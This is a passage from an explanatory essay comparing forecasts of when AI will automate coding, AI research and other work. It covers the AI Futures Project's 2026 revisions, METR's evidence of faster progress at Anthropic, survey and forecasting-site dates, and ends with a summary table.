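| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | – | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | – | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
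| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Lifland's earlier median as early 2032 and attributes the April revision to faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the length of the tasks an Automated Coder must complete, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

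Suppose AI could already do one-hour tasks at that success rate, and a working year is 2,000 hours. An Automated Coder would then be 12.6 doublings and 69 months away on Kokotajlo's old numbers, and 11 doublings and 44 months away on his new ones. Together, two changes that each look modest bring the date forward by about two years, before any of the model's other adjustments.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had accepted much of Kwa's criticism. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they call the weaknesses of the time-horizon method "huge", because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder or how sharply the curve bends. They add two other ways to estimate the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

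The forecasters' preferred method starts from coding uplift, where 1 means no help from AI, and assumes that the gain above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. If the present uplift were only 1.04, an extremely pessimistic estimate from the bottom of the range in a METR study that probably underestimated uplift, the date would be two years later, in spring 2030.

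Uplift is an indirect measure of replacement. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August post objected that engineers might become 20 times as fast without becoming unnecessary, since a company may still need someone who can plan the software. The reply was that AI is already gradually taking over the work and will eventually do all of it. This is plausible for coding, where a program either passes its tests or fails them, but it assumes that no task will remain that AI can't do, and economists worry that one will.

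Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons gave him almost the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each method needs a guess about where the trend should end, and one person made all three guesses. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the authors' existing views may have influenced these guesses, although they tried not to look at the results first.

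The November revision was a response to METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues had calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

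They compared several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Run the full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does at each level of supervision | Late 2027 |
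| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The full model's date is later when only simulations that also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 are kept, because most simulations that reach a speed-up of 1.7 by November have faster growth than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7.

These dates are close together, but the methods share much of their evidence. They rely heavily on data from one company over a short period, and the public can't see the best evidence behind METR's judgment. METR also said that an overall pace of 1.3 times the old one would not be surprising. If AI caused 80% of that smaller increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.24 times the old one, which is far less remarkable. Because the measurement is so uncertain, its strong conflict with the model is partly a reason to doubt the measurement. The model's developers attribute most of the conflict to errors in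 their model.

### From AI research to everything else

The 35–65% estimate also depends on AI that excels at AI research soon becoming equally good at almost all other intellectual work. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings have no bearing on this step. People who expect late dates often accept that AI may automate AI research. They doubt that it can quickly collect the data it needs in fields where learning depends on events outside a computer, so faster progress at Anthropic gives them no reason to change their minds.

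Tadepalli largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but later grew less comfortable with them, partly because more experiment compute may have caused some of the acceleration. Even if AI caused all of Anthropic's acceleration, the objection about other fields would still apply, because the evidence comes from a field with unusually clear measures of success.

A predicted date for the automation of AI research can't be used as a date for superintelligence, let alone for explosive economic growth. Someone could consistently expect AI research to be automated in 2027 and explosive growth to begin in the 2050s.

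### Why close colleagues disagree

Kokotajlo and Lifland work together, use the same model and read the same evidence, but in August their median forecasts for the arrival of the Automated Coder were 26 months apart. Their 90th percentiles, the dates by which each was 90% confident it would have arrived, were 40 years apart. Kokotajlo's was April 2030, Lifland's was October 2070 and Halstead's was January 2050.

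Much of the apparent disagreement between forecasters could come from how likely they think the trend is to break. Lifland thought it would probably continue to an Automated Coder by about 2030, but gave more weight to the possibility that something would break it. If it does break, the model is little help in estimating the delay, which could easily be decades.

Some of the gap comes from different estimates of specific parameters. After coding is automated, the most important one is how quickly AI's research taste improves. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. According to the AI Futures Project, using Lifland's value in Kokotajlo's version of the model lengthens the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. Lifland later raised his estimate to 2.3 after seeing early results from a test of research taste.

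Lifland guesses that much of his remaining disagreement with Kokotajlo over the date of the Automated Coder itself comes from intuition. Kokotajlo feels that recent progress in coding agents, if extended, leads to an Automated Coder by 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels that it will take longer. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader pointed out that their forecasts had not converged even as Kokotajlo's date approached, and Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". Three months later, METR's findings led both of them to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

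### What wider groups expect

The wording of a survey question can move the date by even more. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The AI Futures Project reports that their median date for unaided machines to outperform humans at every possible task was 2047, while their median date for all human occupations to become fully automatable was 2116.

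Those answers are hard to reconcile, because a machine that is better than people at every task should also be able to do every job. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had not worked out a consistent forecast. They also gave different answers depending on whether they were asked how likely a milestone was by a given year or in which year it would reach a given probability. The survey is good evidence that AI researchers had no settled view in 2023, but poor evidence for any particular forecast date. It also predates reasoning models, useful coding agents and every measurement of AI speeding up AI research.

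Forecasting websites give earlier dates. In December 2025 an aggregate of forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold gave even odds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost anything a person can, would arrive by 2030. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August post reported that on 4 September 2026 Metaculus's own median was February 2033. The aggregate combined questions with different definitions of AGI, so the later figure doesn't necessarily mean forecasters had become more sceptical.

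People who run AI companies tend to expect it even sooner. At the end of 2025, the earliest dates from Anthropic and OpenAI were 2027 and 2028. The companies benefit if investors believe such dates, but their leaders also see unreleased models.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts of AI progress with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, though only slightly. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

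Some forecasters who predict a late date for the singularity also underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months, which is a reason to give their dates less weight. But those 18 months were a short period of unusually fast progress, and near-term forecasts don't test beliefs about what happens after AI research is automated. A superforecaster could be wrong about next year's benchmarks and still be right that hospitals, factories and laboratories will change slowly.

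Early forecasts look worse when tracked over longer periods. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level intelligence by 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028. Both started from estimates of the brain's computing power, as Cotra did, so the method alone doesn't determine the date.

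Forecasts also differ because they assume different conditions. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who expects governments to intervene could accept all the project's parameters and still give a later date.

### The dates side by side

The table lists these forecasts with those from earlier sections. The 2023 survey, Cotra's and Davidson's original forecasts, and Erdil's and Barnett's dates all predate the results of 2026. Kwa's model came out two months before Anthropic released Mythos Preview. Jones and Tonetti published in 2026, but their evidence comes from the economy before AI could have had much effect on it.

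| Forecast | Milestone | Central date | Assumption that would move it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | That AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 to January 2030 | How fast coding uplift grows, and whether the trend breaks |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | AI completes tasks that take an expert several months | Mid-2028 | That time horizons keep doubling every three months |
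| METR's simpler model, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research | 2032 | How fast ideas get harder to find, and how fast capability turns into automation |
| Metaculus, September 2026 | AGI | February 2033 | What counts as AGI |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do all cognitive tasks | 2043 | The training compute this requires |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 | The wording of the question: 2116 for all occupations |
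| Cotra, 2020 | A company can afford to train transformative AI | 2050 | The training compute this requires, and the pace of algorithmic progress |
| Barnett, 2025 | US growth above 5% a year | 2035 to 2040 | How soon AI can do most jobs outside research |
| Erdil, 2025 | US growth above 5% a year | 2055 to 2060 | How soon AI handles routine physical work and shows common sense |
| Jones and Tonetti, 2026, computer-pace scenario | Infinite income in the model | Before 2060 | That machines eventually take over every essential task |
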